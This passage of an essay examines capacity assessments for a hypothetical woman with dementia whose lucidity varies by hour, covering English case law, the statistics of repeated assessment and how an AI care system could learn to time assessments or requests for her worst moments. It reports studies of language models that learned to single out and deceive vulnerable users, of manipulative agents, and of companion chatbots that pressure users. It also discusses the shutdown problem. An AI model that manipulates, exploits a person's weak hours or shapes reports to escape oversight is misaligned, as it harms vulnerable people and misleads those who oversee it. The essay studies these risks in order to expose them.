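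That approach is sensible for someone who is mostly content and occasionally angry about something else, but it fits less well if a person objects to the place itself every morning. Kelly and colleagues quote the judges as saying that an objection should be respected and will usually mean that a person detained by others has lost her liberty. A woman who asks at ten to go home and sits contentedly at seven surely also raises the kind of serious doubt that rules out inferring consent, provided that her assessor knows about both.

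It is also unclear how many hours of unwilling confinement would matter. Kelly and colleagues observe that the judges did not specifically discuss duration. The European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the right to liberty that the UK courts apply, has held that very short periods can count. *Mental Capacity Report* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the court's June 2026 judgment in *CP v Spain*, which refers to an earlier case where police and ambulance staff unlawfully held a man for about six hours.

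CP was a pregnant woman who wanted to give birth at home, but a Spanish court ordered her admission to hospital. Police arrived at half past three and talked to her and her partner without entering the house, and at ten to five she accepted that she had to go. She later said that the police had put pressure on her. The European Court found no coercion that affected her liberty and no deprivation of liberty. Nobody had found that she lacked capacity, so the case is only indirect evidence of how courts would treat a woman with dementia. But the court did give weight to agreement that followed more than an hour of persuasion.

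Early decisions in England have dealt more clearly with sedation and objection than with changing wishes. *When compliance is not consent* (Open Justice Court of Protection Project, 2026) describes a hearing at which a lawyer said the local authority did not know a man's current wishes and needed to speak to him. The judge thought the man's medication would probably make any apparent consent invalid anyway. In a case about a woman's hospital treatment during childbirth, Ruck Keene and colleagues report that the lawyers on both sides accepted that the plan would deprive her of liberty. The plan allowed sedation and restraint by up to six staff, and she was likely to object.

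Other people who can't consent may still not be deprived of their liberty. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* reports that the judge found AR could not validly consent, but that the restrictions on him were not severe enough to deprive him of his liberty. The local authority had agreed to pay for an advocate for 12 months. Judges also don't yet apply the ruling uniformly. Ruck Keene and colleagues find the first reported case, *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision about MEG, because the judge thought P was "very likely" deprived of liberty although P's restrictions appeared less extensive than MEG's.

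The ruling can remove the checks that protect a person. Existing authorisations remain valid, according to a senior judge's update in July 2026. But an observer reports in *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection Project, 2026) that some people who had gone to court to challenge their authorisations learned that they were no longer considered deprived of liberty. Their authorisations ended, although their homes and care had not changed.

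In the hypothetical case, the longitudinal approach and the 2026 ruling could together allow the woman's condition in the evening to deprive her of both the right to refuse and independent checks on those who decide for her. If a court takes the longitudinal view and declares that she lacks capacity to decide about her home and care, others must consider her refusal at ten in the morning but can override it. If staff also record her attitude only in the evening, when she seems content, they may conclude that she consents and needs no independent checks.

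### From one bad hour to standing authority

A finding of incapacity for a single decision applies only to that decision. If the woman fails an assessment about the care home at half past six, someone can assess her again the next morning before anything irreversible happens. But if the finding is that she lacks capacity "to make decisions about her care", carers may rely on it at breakfast, when she could decide for herself, and again the next week, without anyone reassessing her. One badly timed appointment could therefore give other people standing authority over a large part of her life.

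A finding that she has capacity gives her no equivalent protection. She was already presumed to have capacity, so her position doesn't change, and anyone with a reasonable doubt can ask for another assessment. A system whose goal was to make the move happen could keep booking assessments until one found that she lacked capacity. The next section discusses how likely this is to work.

The need for her consent would not usually prevent an assessment. In *A Local Authority v AC* (2026), Mr Justice Hayden held that whether to undergo a capacity assessment was a welfare decision, which the Court of Protection had to make if AC could not. But AC's relatives were facing criminal charges over her marriage and wanted an assessment to support their defence. Ruck Keene and colleagues argue that the ruling should be limited at first to that unusual situation. In ordinary care, they say, the professional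 who needs to know whether a person has capacity decides whether to assess them.

AW's case shows how long a provisional finding can last. In May 2024 an assessment found that she could make decisions about her home and care. In June a psychologist at the hospital trust concluded that she couldn't, even when she was fairly settled. In July another assessment found that she could enter into a tenancy. Throughout, courts authorised arrangements that deprived her of liberty, including locked doors, two staff with her at almost all times, and force if she tried to leave. In April 2025 Henke made a further interim order, which required only "reason to believe" that AW lacked capacity. Five weeks later, after hearing the expert in person, she found that AW had capacity.

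The courts had strong reasons for caution, since AW had taken an overdose the previous November. But Henke acknowledged that AW had lived under these restrictions for about a year, partly because of interim declarations that the evidence did not support once the court tested it. The expert's report, due in December 2024, did not arrive until April 2025. In a case like this, each delay in gathering evidence keeps the person under restrictions that may have no proper basis.

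Hedley's safeguards would limit the harm of a lasting finding if carers followed them. Carers would listen most carefully to the woman in her clearest hours and reopen decisions when she regained capacity. But they would have to notice when she was thinking clearly, and a busy care worker who sees a finding of incapacity at the start of the file has little reason to check. If the system also wrote the daily summary, it could leave out the mornings when she was thinking clearly without stating anything false.

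The evidence for a lasting finding should cover all the hours to which the finding applies. PG's psychologist had known her for about four years and had seen her both calm and distressed, so he could describe how her abilities changed. A social worker who sees the woman once, at half past six in the evening, can report only what she could do then. Nobody should use that report to decide who makes her morning decisions, such as what she eats for breakfast.

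## How the choice of moment changes the result

If a system keeps booking assessments until the woman fails one, she will probably fail eventually, and how soon depends mostly on the hour the system picks. Simple arithmetic shows how much the hour matters, though all the figures for the woman are hypothetical because nobody has measured them in a real person.

Let p(t) be the chance that an assessor who sees her at time t finds her unable to decide about the care home. Suppose it is 5 per cent at 9 am, 15 per cent at 2 pm and 50 per cent at 6 pm.

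### One assessment

If someone assessed her at one of these three hours, chosen at random, the chance of finding her incapable would be the average, about 23 per cent. She can therefore make this decision more often than not. But an assessor who saw her only at six would find her incapable half the time, ten times as often as one who saw her only at nine.

Some of these findings would be mistakes. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of patients without severe mental illness. Clinicians recognised only 42 per cent of the patients who lacked capacity. They were 7.9 times as likely to find incapacity in a patient who lacked capacity as in one who had it, which implies that they wrongly judged about 5 per cent of capable patients to lack capacity (42 divided by 7.9). If that rate applied to the woman, she would fail about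 one morning assessment in twenty even if she had capacity every morning.

Better instruments don't remove the problem. Sessums and Zembrzuska recommend a structured interview called the Aid to Capacity Evaluation. Its published likelihood ratios imply that it identifies about 81 per cent of incapable patients but wrongly classifies about 10 per cent of capable ones as incapable. These averages may also be a poor guide to borderline cases. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* studied newly admitted hospital patients and found that 38 of the 52 who lacked capacity were obviously incapable (for example, unconscious). It took a psychiatrist to identify the other 14, and the woman at six in the evening is more like them.

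### Repeated assessments

Suppose the system books n assessments, and the people around the woman act on any failure and ignore the passes. Her chance of passing one assessment is 1 − p. If the results are independent, her chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n, so her chance of failing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Rule for finding her incapable | 9 a.m. | 2 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single assessment | 5% | 15% | 50% |
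| Fails at least one of five | 23% | 56% | 97% |
| Fails at least one of ten | 40% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Fails at least two of three | 0.7% | 6% | 50% |

Repeating the assessment is dangerous even in the morning, when ten assessments give a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure. On average, the system would get its first failure at the second appointment if it assessed the person in the evening, compared with the twentieth if it did so in the morning.

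Statisticians call a similar practice optional stopping. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a psychologist who tests volunteers one by one and recalculates a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect) as she goes. She stops once it falls to 0.05. If she had fixed the number of volunteers in advance, her chance of a false alarm would have been at most 5 per cent. If she can continue indefinitely, she is typically certain to get one eventually, which statisticians sometimes call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". This is hard to detect from her data alone, because the fault lies in how she decided to stop.

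The social worker's report that the woman failed her assessment on Thursday evening would be accurate, and so would the reports that she passed on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. But someone who reads only Thursday's report can't tell whether that assessment was her first or her fourth.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the usual worry that optional stopping inflates error rates, because an error rate belongs to the conclusion a researcher actually reports. A researcher who planned five looks at the data but drew her conclusion from three should adjust for three. Similarly, the claim that a person could not make a decision at six on Thursday has the error rate of one assessment. Anyone who claims more generally that she cannot make the decision is describing the whole week, and should take the week's other assessments into account.

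### When the results are not independent

Real assessments of the same person tend to agree, so repeating them is less effective. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers separately assess 55 newly admitted patients, one to seven days apart. One interviewer found 24 patients incapable and the other found 25. They agreed on 50 of the 55 patients (91 per cent).

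It follows that 22 patients failed both assessments and 27 (49 per cent) failed at least one. If the two results had been unrelated, about 69 per cent would have failed at least one. The second assessment therefore added very few failures, presumably because most patients were either clearly capable or clearly incapable both times.

The effect of repeating the woman's assessment depends on why her chance of failing is 50 per cent. If she is clear on some evenings and muddled on others, each appointment gives her a new chance to fail, and her chance of failing at least one of five is 97 per cent. If she is much the same every evening, and the 50 per cent only reflects our uncertainty about which side of the threshold she is on, all five results will be the same and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

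The truth could easily lie in between. If there is a one-half probability that all her results match the first one, and they are otherwise independent, five evening assessments produce at least one failure 73 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.82, the level of agreement beyond chance that Cairns and colleagues measured, that figure falls to 58 per cent. Ten morning assessments then produce at least one failure 11 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if the results were fully independent. When results are this consistent, the choice of hour matters far more than the number of attempts.

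Whoever arranges repeated assessments can partly control how similar the results are. *Confusion Assessment Protocol*, an Italian study of a scale for confusion, reports agreement of 0.76 between different raters on the same day but only 0.45 for the same rater on different days, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The scale doesn't measure capacity, but the result suggests that assessments on different days would be more independent than several in one evening.

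Changing the assessor or the method may help too. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) asked five doctors from different specialties to judge 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in unstructured interviews. The doctors' scores varied widely, perhaps partly because each doctor used scenarios from their own field. In *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity*, Gurrera, Karel and colleagues (2007) compared three instruments on 79 people in a study of mild to moderate dementia and found only fair agreement about overall capacity. However, in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024) concluded from 20 studies that reliable assessment is feasible, although the share of patients found capable varied widely with the setting, the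 decision and the method.

Clinicians disagree about what fluctuation says about capacity. When Cairns and colleagues asked a panel of senior clinicians to judge transcripts of the interviews, some accepted a temporary glimpse of insight as evidence that a patient could appreciate her situation, while others treated any significant fluctuation as a sign of impairment. A system that learned which local assessors took the stricter view could raise p(t) through the choice of assessor, without changing the time of the assessment.

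### Requiring more than one failure

One remedy is to require two failures in three assessments. This majority rule makes the more likely result of a single assessment even more likely. If the results are independent, the chance of at least two failures is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the chance of failing one assessment. At nine in the morning it is 0.7 per cent, so the rule nearly eliminates chance failures. At six in the evening it is 50 per cent, the same as for one assessment. If her evening chance of failing one assessment were 60 per cent, the rule would raise it to 65.

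The rule works much better if the three assessments take place at different hours. With assessments at nine, two and six, the chance of at least two failures is 10 per cent. If a finding of incapacity always required her to fail a single assessment at nine, the chance of that finding couldn't exceed 5 per cent, however many evening assessments she failed.

A more general remedy for the problem of repeated testing is the e-value, a score for the evidence against a hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that a researcher who waits until the score reaches 20 before rejecting the hypothesis keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and that with a suitable running score she can stop testing at any time.

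For the woman, the score could start at 1 and compare a 50 per cent failure rate with a 5 per cent one. Each failure would multiply it by 10 (50 divided by 5), and each pass by about 0.53 (50 divided by 95). One failure would not be enough to reach 20, but two in a row would take the score to 100. If her chance of failing each assessment never exceeded 5 per cent, whatever the earlier results, the score would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, even if the assessments went on for years.

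This method takes longer to establish real incapacity. Five independent evening assessments would take the score to 20 only 69 per cent of the time, but would produce at least one failure 97 per cent of the time. The method also doesn't correct for a biased choice of hour. If every assessment is at six, the score will soon reach 20. That result is correct for six o'clock, because she does fail more than 5 per cent of assessments then, but it would be a mistake to apply it to her mornings.

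### Repeated requests

The same arithmetic applies to asking for her agreement. Suppose she agrees to the move 20 per cent of the time when the system asks in the morning and 45 per cent when it asks in the evening. If one yes is enough and her answers are independent, three evening requests produce at least one yes 83 per cent of the time, and three morning requests 49 per cent. Her refusals don't protect her much, because the system can keep asking until she says yes.

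Independence is again doubtful, since someone who has refused once may be more determined than average. Frenda and colleagues' false-confession experiment provides a rough check because it asked students to sign more than once. If the students' two answers had been independent, 75 per cent of the sleepless students and 33 per cent of the rested ones would have signed by the second request. The actual figures were 68 and 39 per cent. Independence was therefore a reasonable approximation for two requests, though it might be badly wrong by the fifth.

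If the system had to ask her again the next morning and needed a yes both times, an evening request's chance of success would fall from 45 to 9 per cent, assuming her two answers were independent.

A system could also combine an assessment with a request. Suppose that the move always goes ahead if the woman is found to lack capacity, and that if she passes, her chances of agreeing are the same as before. At nine in the morning the move goes ahead 24 per cent of the time, 5 per cent because she fails and 19 per cent because she passes and then agrees. At six it goes ahead 72.5 per cent of the time.

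Her answer may also affect the assessment. Cairns and colleagues thought their raters were probably biased towards finding capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. If social workers have the same bias, they will tend to accept a tired yes at six as valid consent, but will doubt that she can decide if she refuses.

### The incentive to choose her worst hour

Suppose the system tries to achieve the best outcome by its own estimate. Let V1 be the value it places on its own plan, the move, and V0 the value it places on whatever she would choose for herself. If a finding of incapacity leads to the plan, the expected value of an assessment at time t is

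p(t)V1 + (1 − p(t))V0,

which is the same as V0 + p(t)(V1 − V0). Only p(t) depends on the hour. If V1 is greater than V0, the total is highest when p(t) is highest, so the system does best by choosing her worst hour.

For example, if V1 is 10 and V0 is 6, an assessment at nine is worth 6.2 and one at six is worth 8. A much weaker preference would lead to the same choice. If V1 were 6.1, the system would gain only 0.045 by waiting until the evening, but it would still wait unless something else counted against it. The system doesn't have to be malicious, misjudge her welfare or enter anything false in her records.

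V0 depends partly on how likely she is to agree. If she were certain to agree, V0 would equal V1 and the system would gain nothing from a finding of incapacity. It gains most when she is certain to refuse, so its incentive to seek that finding is strongest with people who refuse most firmly.

The result holds only if the system has some control over the appointment, has a rough idea of how p(t) varies, and the value it gives each outcome doesn't depend on the hour. In the example, the system would choose the morning if evening appointments upset her and it counted that as a loss of more than 1.8.

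The result also depends on the assumption that a finding of incapacity makes the plan more likely to go ahead. Suppose she would agree to the move 20 per cent of the time, and the people making the best-interests decision gave so much weight to her morning refusals that they also approved it only 20 per cent of the time. The system would then have no incentive to seek the finding. This assumption may be the easiest for other people to change, because it depends on how they treat her known wishes rather than on the system's design.

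### Giving weight to her own decision

The formula leaves out any value in her deciding for herself. Suppose the system adds an amount R to the outcome whenever she decides. The evening remains the best time until R exceeds V1 − V0, which is 4 in the example. With R at 3, an assessment at six is worth 9.5 and one at nine is worth 9.05. With R at 5, the figures are 10.5 and 10.95, so the system chooses the morning. A small weight on her autonomy therefore does not change the chosen hour, and the weight needed to change it grows with the system's confidence in its own plan.

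Even a large R could go wrong. If the system earns R whenever she passes an assessment and gives an answer, it can still get its plan by asking her at five, when she is capable but tired. It might also avoid raising real doubts about her capacity. R would have to depend on her making the decision when she is thinking clearly.

Another possibility is to make V1 and V0 equal, so that the system has nothing to gain from favoring either result. Researchers have studied a similar question in the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off and doesn't manipulate whether they do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes utility indifference, in which a system that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. In the woman's case, the system would receive the same reward whether or not she was found to have capacity.

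That removes the incentive in the formula but possibly not every related one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a naive version, which sets the payment only once the system reaches the point where someone could press the button, can still give the system a reason to avoid that point. A care system could likewise be indifferent to the result of an assessment and still try to avoid having one, for instance by telling her in the evening that the car is waiting. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that indifference doesn't cancel a separate incentive to press or disable the button. If evening appointments saved money on carers and the system's objective included cost, the system would still favour them.

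*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference benefits the user under certain conditions, including that the system's behaviour leaves the person in charge vigilant. Indifference alone does not ensure that anyone is watching when the appointments take place.

It is also debatable whether the system should avoid all influence over the finding. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which the agent must not try to prevent or cause the button being pressed. The paper drops the ban on causing the press, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, if the woman has started leaving the gas on, the system should probably tell someone that her capacity needs assessing, even though this makes a finding of incapacity more likely. It can do that without choosing six o'clock for the appointment.

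## How an AI system could find or learn the moments that suit its aim

An AI system that would gain from the woman's worst hour has to identify it. The system might use sensors to detect when she is confused, tired or drunk, or it might record which requests succeed at which times of day without ever measuring her state. Researchers have built parts of both methods, mostly to help people.

### Sensing a person's state

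Automatic detection of sundowning is still largely a plan. In *Bridging Gaps in Sundown Syndrome Research*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 empirical studies and proposed a platform that would combine several kinds of sensor to predict, diagnose and monitor the condition. They say devices such as cameras, smartwatches, radar and Wi-Fi make this increasingly feasible. Because the platform is only a proposal, its accuracy is still unknown.

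A household system might use their definition of sundowning, under which symptoms can count if they are worse in the evening than in the morning, appear only in the evening, or peak then. A system that was with the woman all day could compare her evenings with her own mornings, without needing to know how she compares with other patients. Like the incident logs on the English wards, though, it would probably pick up agitation more easily than quiet confusion.

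Researchers have got much further with detecting alcohol than with detecting capacity, partly because they can check a detector's result immediately with a breath test, and there is no equivalent check for capacity.

Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025), in *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, analysed data from 121 people who drank alcohol under supervision and walked along a hospital corridor with a phone strapped to their waist. Their model used the phone's movements to distinguish drunk from sober walking with 93 per cent accuracy. High accuracy was easier to reach because about 14 million of the 18 million sensor readings came from sober walking, so a model that always predicted "sober" would be right about 78 per cent of the time. Their model scored 0.87 on a fairer measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses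 cases or raises false alarms.

Uche and colleagues had not yet tested the model on people who already walk unsteadily, and they note that stress, injury and tiredness also affect how people walk. An elderly woman with a bad hip could easily set off a false alarm. False alarms would be a serious fault in a device meant to stop drunk driving, but they matter less in a system meant to find moments when she is below her best, since tiredness would suit that purpose as well as alcohol.

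An earlier experiment detected drunkenness from side-to-side sway with 90 per cent accuracy, according to Stanford Medicine (2020). The researcher Brian Suffoletto said that a phone would first have to measure how its owner walks when sober, because gait differs so much between people. This is an obstacle for an app that someone installs in a bar, but a system the woman had used for months would already have the measurements.

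Suffoletto later tested whether changes in a person's voice could reveal intoxication. Medical Xpress' *Smartphones and smart speakers may be able to detect alcohol intoxication* (2023) reports that 18 adults read tongue twisters aloud before drinking and hourly for up to seven hours afterwards, with a phone within two feet of them. Changes in their voices predicted intoxication with 98 per cent accuracy. Suffoletto said the method needed much larger studies, with people from many ethnic backgrounds.

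An older result supports Suffoletto's caution. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011), in *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, tested a program on recordings in which half the speakers were drunk, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The program scored 66.6 per cent. The 79 people who listened to such recordings averaged 55.8 per cent, and the best of them reached 70. Better methods probably explain part of the difference from Suffoletto's 98 per cent, but his small group, set phrases and nearby microphone may explain some of it too.

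Phones can also pick up signs of a person's state from ordinary use. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes a month-long study of young adults with a history of hazardous drinking. Heavy drinking was associated with the time of day, the day of the week, screen time and how often people pressed keys. In another study, people with alcohol-related liver disease had stronger cravings when they were lonely, stressed or anxious, which the researchers inferred mainly from their movements becoming less varied. Predictions based on these associations would often be wrong about a particular person on a particular evening.

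However, a detector doesn't have to be very accurate to help someone choose a moment. Suppose the woman is confused for a fifth of her waking hours, and a hypothetical detector raises an alarm in 80 per cent of her confused moments and 10 per cent of her clear ones. If the system asked only when there was an alarm, she would be confused 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it asked at random. If it asked only when there was no alarm, she would be confused about 5 per cent of the time. A carer could use the same detector to follow the best-time rule.

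Suffoletto wanted to send people a reminder of their limits as they started drinking, because such messages work less well once someone is very drunk. Anyone who wanted careless agreement could use the same signal but wait an hour longer before asking.

### Predicting when someone will respond

Developers of health apps have studied how to time support. Their "just-in-time adaptive interventions" offer it when a person needs it and can use it. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) identifies two things that make a moment right. The first is vulnerability, when the person is at greater risk of a bad outcome, for instance because she is very stressed. The second is receptivity, when she can receive, process and use the support. Someone who is driving, for example, is not receptive to a message about sitting too long.

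Researchers first asked whether a phone could predict receptivity. In *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019) used data from 189 people who used Ally, a chatbot that encourages walking, for six weeks. Their models' inputs included location, activity, time of day and battery level. The best F1 score was 77 per cent higher than a random classifier's, but *Machine Learning-based Context-Aware EMAs* (2025) gives it as only 0.31. That paper also reports that a model with data from wearable sensors did better when tested on recorded data.

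Mishra and colleagues then tested models for timing Ally's messages to 83 people over three weeks. For each message, the app picked a method at random. The control method sent the message at a random time. A "static" model used what the researchers had learned from the earlier group. An "adaptive" model, added after the first week, kept updating from each person's own behaviour. Because the method was picked at random for each message, differences in response between the methods are good evidence of the effect of timing.

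People were up to 40 per cent more receptive to messages timed by the models than to randomly timed ones. Over the three weeks, they became less receptive to the randomly timed messages, stayed about as receptive to those from the static model, and became more receptive to those from the adaptive one. So a prediction method that had seemed rather weak was enough to change what people did, and it improved as it learned about them.

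Timing doesn't always help. Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier trial of a stress-management app in which people responded no differently to messages sent at predicted good moments than to messages sent at random. They think the trial's data were less informative and too sparse for each person. They also cite a study of more than 680,000 phone users, whose response times were up to 49 per cent shorter when notifications arrived at a break in activity, such as when they stopped walking. In another study, people were more likely to engage with entertaining content when a model judged that they were bored. That study is the closest of these to a timed request, because the model chose moments by the user's likely state of mind.

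The health-app studies show that software can learn when people will reply to a chatbot about walking. People who reply may still refuse what they are asked, so the studies don't show that software can learn when people will give in, particularly on a decision as serious as leaving their home.

Choosing moments when people are likely to respond can also distort what they report, even if nobody wants a particular answer. For *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) sent 45 healthy adults ten short mood surveys a day for ten days, at random times. The participants also wore sensors that recorded their heart activity, skin and movement. The team used these recordings to estimate participants' moods when they ignored a survey, then modelled what would have happened if the system had sent surveys only when an answer was likely.

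Reported negative mood would have been more than 3 points lower on a scale from 13 to 91, or 0.29 standard deviations. A system that waited for likely answers would have missed many of people's bad moments, because they apparently answered more readily when they felt good. The result depends on estimated moods, and the participants were mostly women in their twenties. But it shows how a system could produce a misleading picture of someone just by trying to get more replies. If a household system asked the woman how she liked her living arrangements only when she was likely to answer, her family might read a month of contented replies and never learn about the mornings when she wouldn't talk.

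### Learning from agreement

A system can also end up with bad timing if its developers reward it for agreement and let it choose when to ask. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Suppose the household system gets 1 point when the woman agrees to a request and nothing when she refuses. It keeps an average score for each time of day and usually asks at the time with the highest average, but it occasionally tries another in case the averages are misleading.

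In the earlier example, she agreed to 20 per cent of requests in the morning and 45 per cent in the evening. If her answers are independent, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the evening will have the better record after ten requests at each time. If it does, the system will then ask mostly in the evening. It can learn to do this without any concept of tiredness or confusion, even if its developers have never heard of sundowning.

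The system can't learn this from the move to the care home, because she only has to agree to it once, but it can learn from small requests. A system that ran her household might ask whether she would take a bath, let in a new carer or move an appointment, and at one request a day it would make twenty in less than three weeks. It could then raise the subject of the move at the hour that had worked for baths. This might fail, since a tired woman may accept a bath to end a conversation and still be unwilling to give up her flat.

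A company could also pool the records of thousands of households and might derive a general rule that people with dementia agree more often in the evening. The rule would be wrong for some of them, but following it would still raise the average rate of agreement. A product team could reach the same result without a learning algorithm if it tested a consent reminder at two times of day and kept the one that more people accepted, and the team could think of this as routine testing.

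A language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, might not need trial and error to find such moments. It is trained on a vast amount of text, much of it about medicine, which probably includes descriptions of sundowning. If the model's goal were to make the move happen and it controlled the diary, it could infer that six o'clock was a promising time for the assessment.

The hour a system learns to prefer depends on what it is rewarded for. If any reply counts, a clear refusal is as good as a yes, and the system would probably favour hours when the woman is willing to talk, which King and colleagues' results suggest would be her better hours. If only agreement counts, the system would learn to avoid her clear mornings, because that is when she refuses. If the reward comes when she has moved, a finding that she lacks capacity can also help the system earn it.

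When the reward arrives also matters. Suppose a person agrees to something at six in the evening and takes it back at breakfast. A system that scores the answer at six counts a success, whereas one that waits until noon the next day would learn that evening agreements often don't last. Scoring later would remove some of the advantage of asking people when they are tired, provided that they remember what they agreed to and feel able to object.

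### Models that learned to single out some users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model trained on users' approval would learn to exploit the people who are easiest to influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies, much as real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings over several rounds.

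In one setting studied by Williams and colleagues, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most preferred honest advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent did so, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it still singled them out when it was not told that they were gullible.

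To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary safety examples until these made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data, which often helped, but not always. In one setting, where a chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, the original training had taught it to claim success. With the filter in place, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to identify as a fault.

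Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the models no worse after training than before. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were exploitable, the difference in scores disappeared. Tests that used average users were bound to miss behaviour aimed at a few unusual ones. Similarly, an inspector who talked to the household system only in the mornings might find nothing wrong with it.

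The researchers also asked a model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful replies by the user's well-being, and it often seemed willing to deceive people for their supposed good. This resembles the household system's belief that the move would benefit the woman. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weak evidence of anything like a motive.

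The experiment had no real users and did not involve timing. Its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. Similar behaviour appeared in a second model family, Gemma 2, but all the models were small by current standards. The results show what this kind of reward can produce in a language model, but not how often it happens in products.

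The biggest difference between these results and a timed request is that the models distinguished between people, whereas the household system would have to distinguish between hours of one person's day. In principle this requires no new ability. The models relied on cues in the text, and the woman's conversation at six would also contain cues, such as repeated questions and unfinished sentences. A household system would also have far more information about its user than a chatbot has about a stranger. Williams and colleagues point out that models trained on the ratings of paid assessors usually have no information about them, and so can only learn tricks that work on assessors in general.

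Later evidence from real users supports one part of the argument, that people's approval can reward harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

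Severe forms were rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which would be about 5,000 in a sample of this size. Disempowerment potential was generally more likely when the user appeared more vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

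Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer and is used to train assistants. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher. So replacing raw clicks with a model of people's preferences does not remove the problem.

The high ratings have other possible explanations. Only some users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Some may also want an assistant to decide for them and be satisfied when it does. Disempowerment potential increased in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why, and a change in who gave ratings might account for it. For privacy reasons, they analysed each conversation on its own, so they could see that a user seemed vulnerable but not whether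 the assistant treated the same person differently on a better day.

### Influence on people

A system that found the right moment would still have to influence the person. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents and asked them to make hypothetical choices about money or emotional problems. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a list of known psychological tactics from the researchers.

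In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was roughly 60 per cent with the manipulative agents. The paper gives the helpful agent's rate as 35.8 per cent in its summary and 28.3 per cent in its results, but both figures are far below 60 per cent. Giving an agent a list of tactics as well as a hidden goal made little difference to how often people switched.

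Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of those who used the second agent and 29 per cent of those who used the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Fewer than 10 per cent did so in the emotional scenarios. A conversation about a care home involves both money and feelings, and someone with dementia might be less likely than these participants to notice an ulterior motive.

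The researchers told the agents to manipulate people, so the experiment can't show that a system would start doing so by itself. It also provides little evidence about weak moments, because the team screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress and did not vary the timing of choices. In the emotional scenarios, participants were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option later in the session. This evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and growing trust in the agent could explain it as well as tiredness could.

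Products already in use provide a different kind of evidence. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. All were between 18 and 25 at the time, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed people into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker also cite earlier work on companions that act disappointed when users leave.

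A goodbye is well suited to emotional pressure because the user has announced a decision but not yet carried it out, and she may find it hard to walk away from someone who seems hurt. The companions are a real example of software applying such pressure when a user might otherwise stop using it. But something the user says triggers the pressure, and nothing suggests that the companions waited until she was tired.

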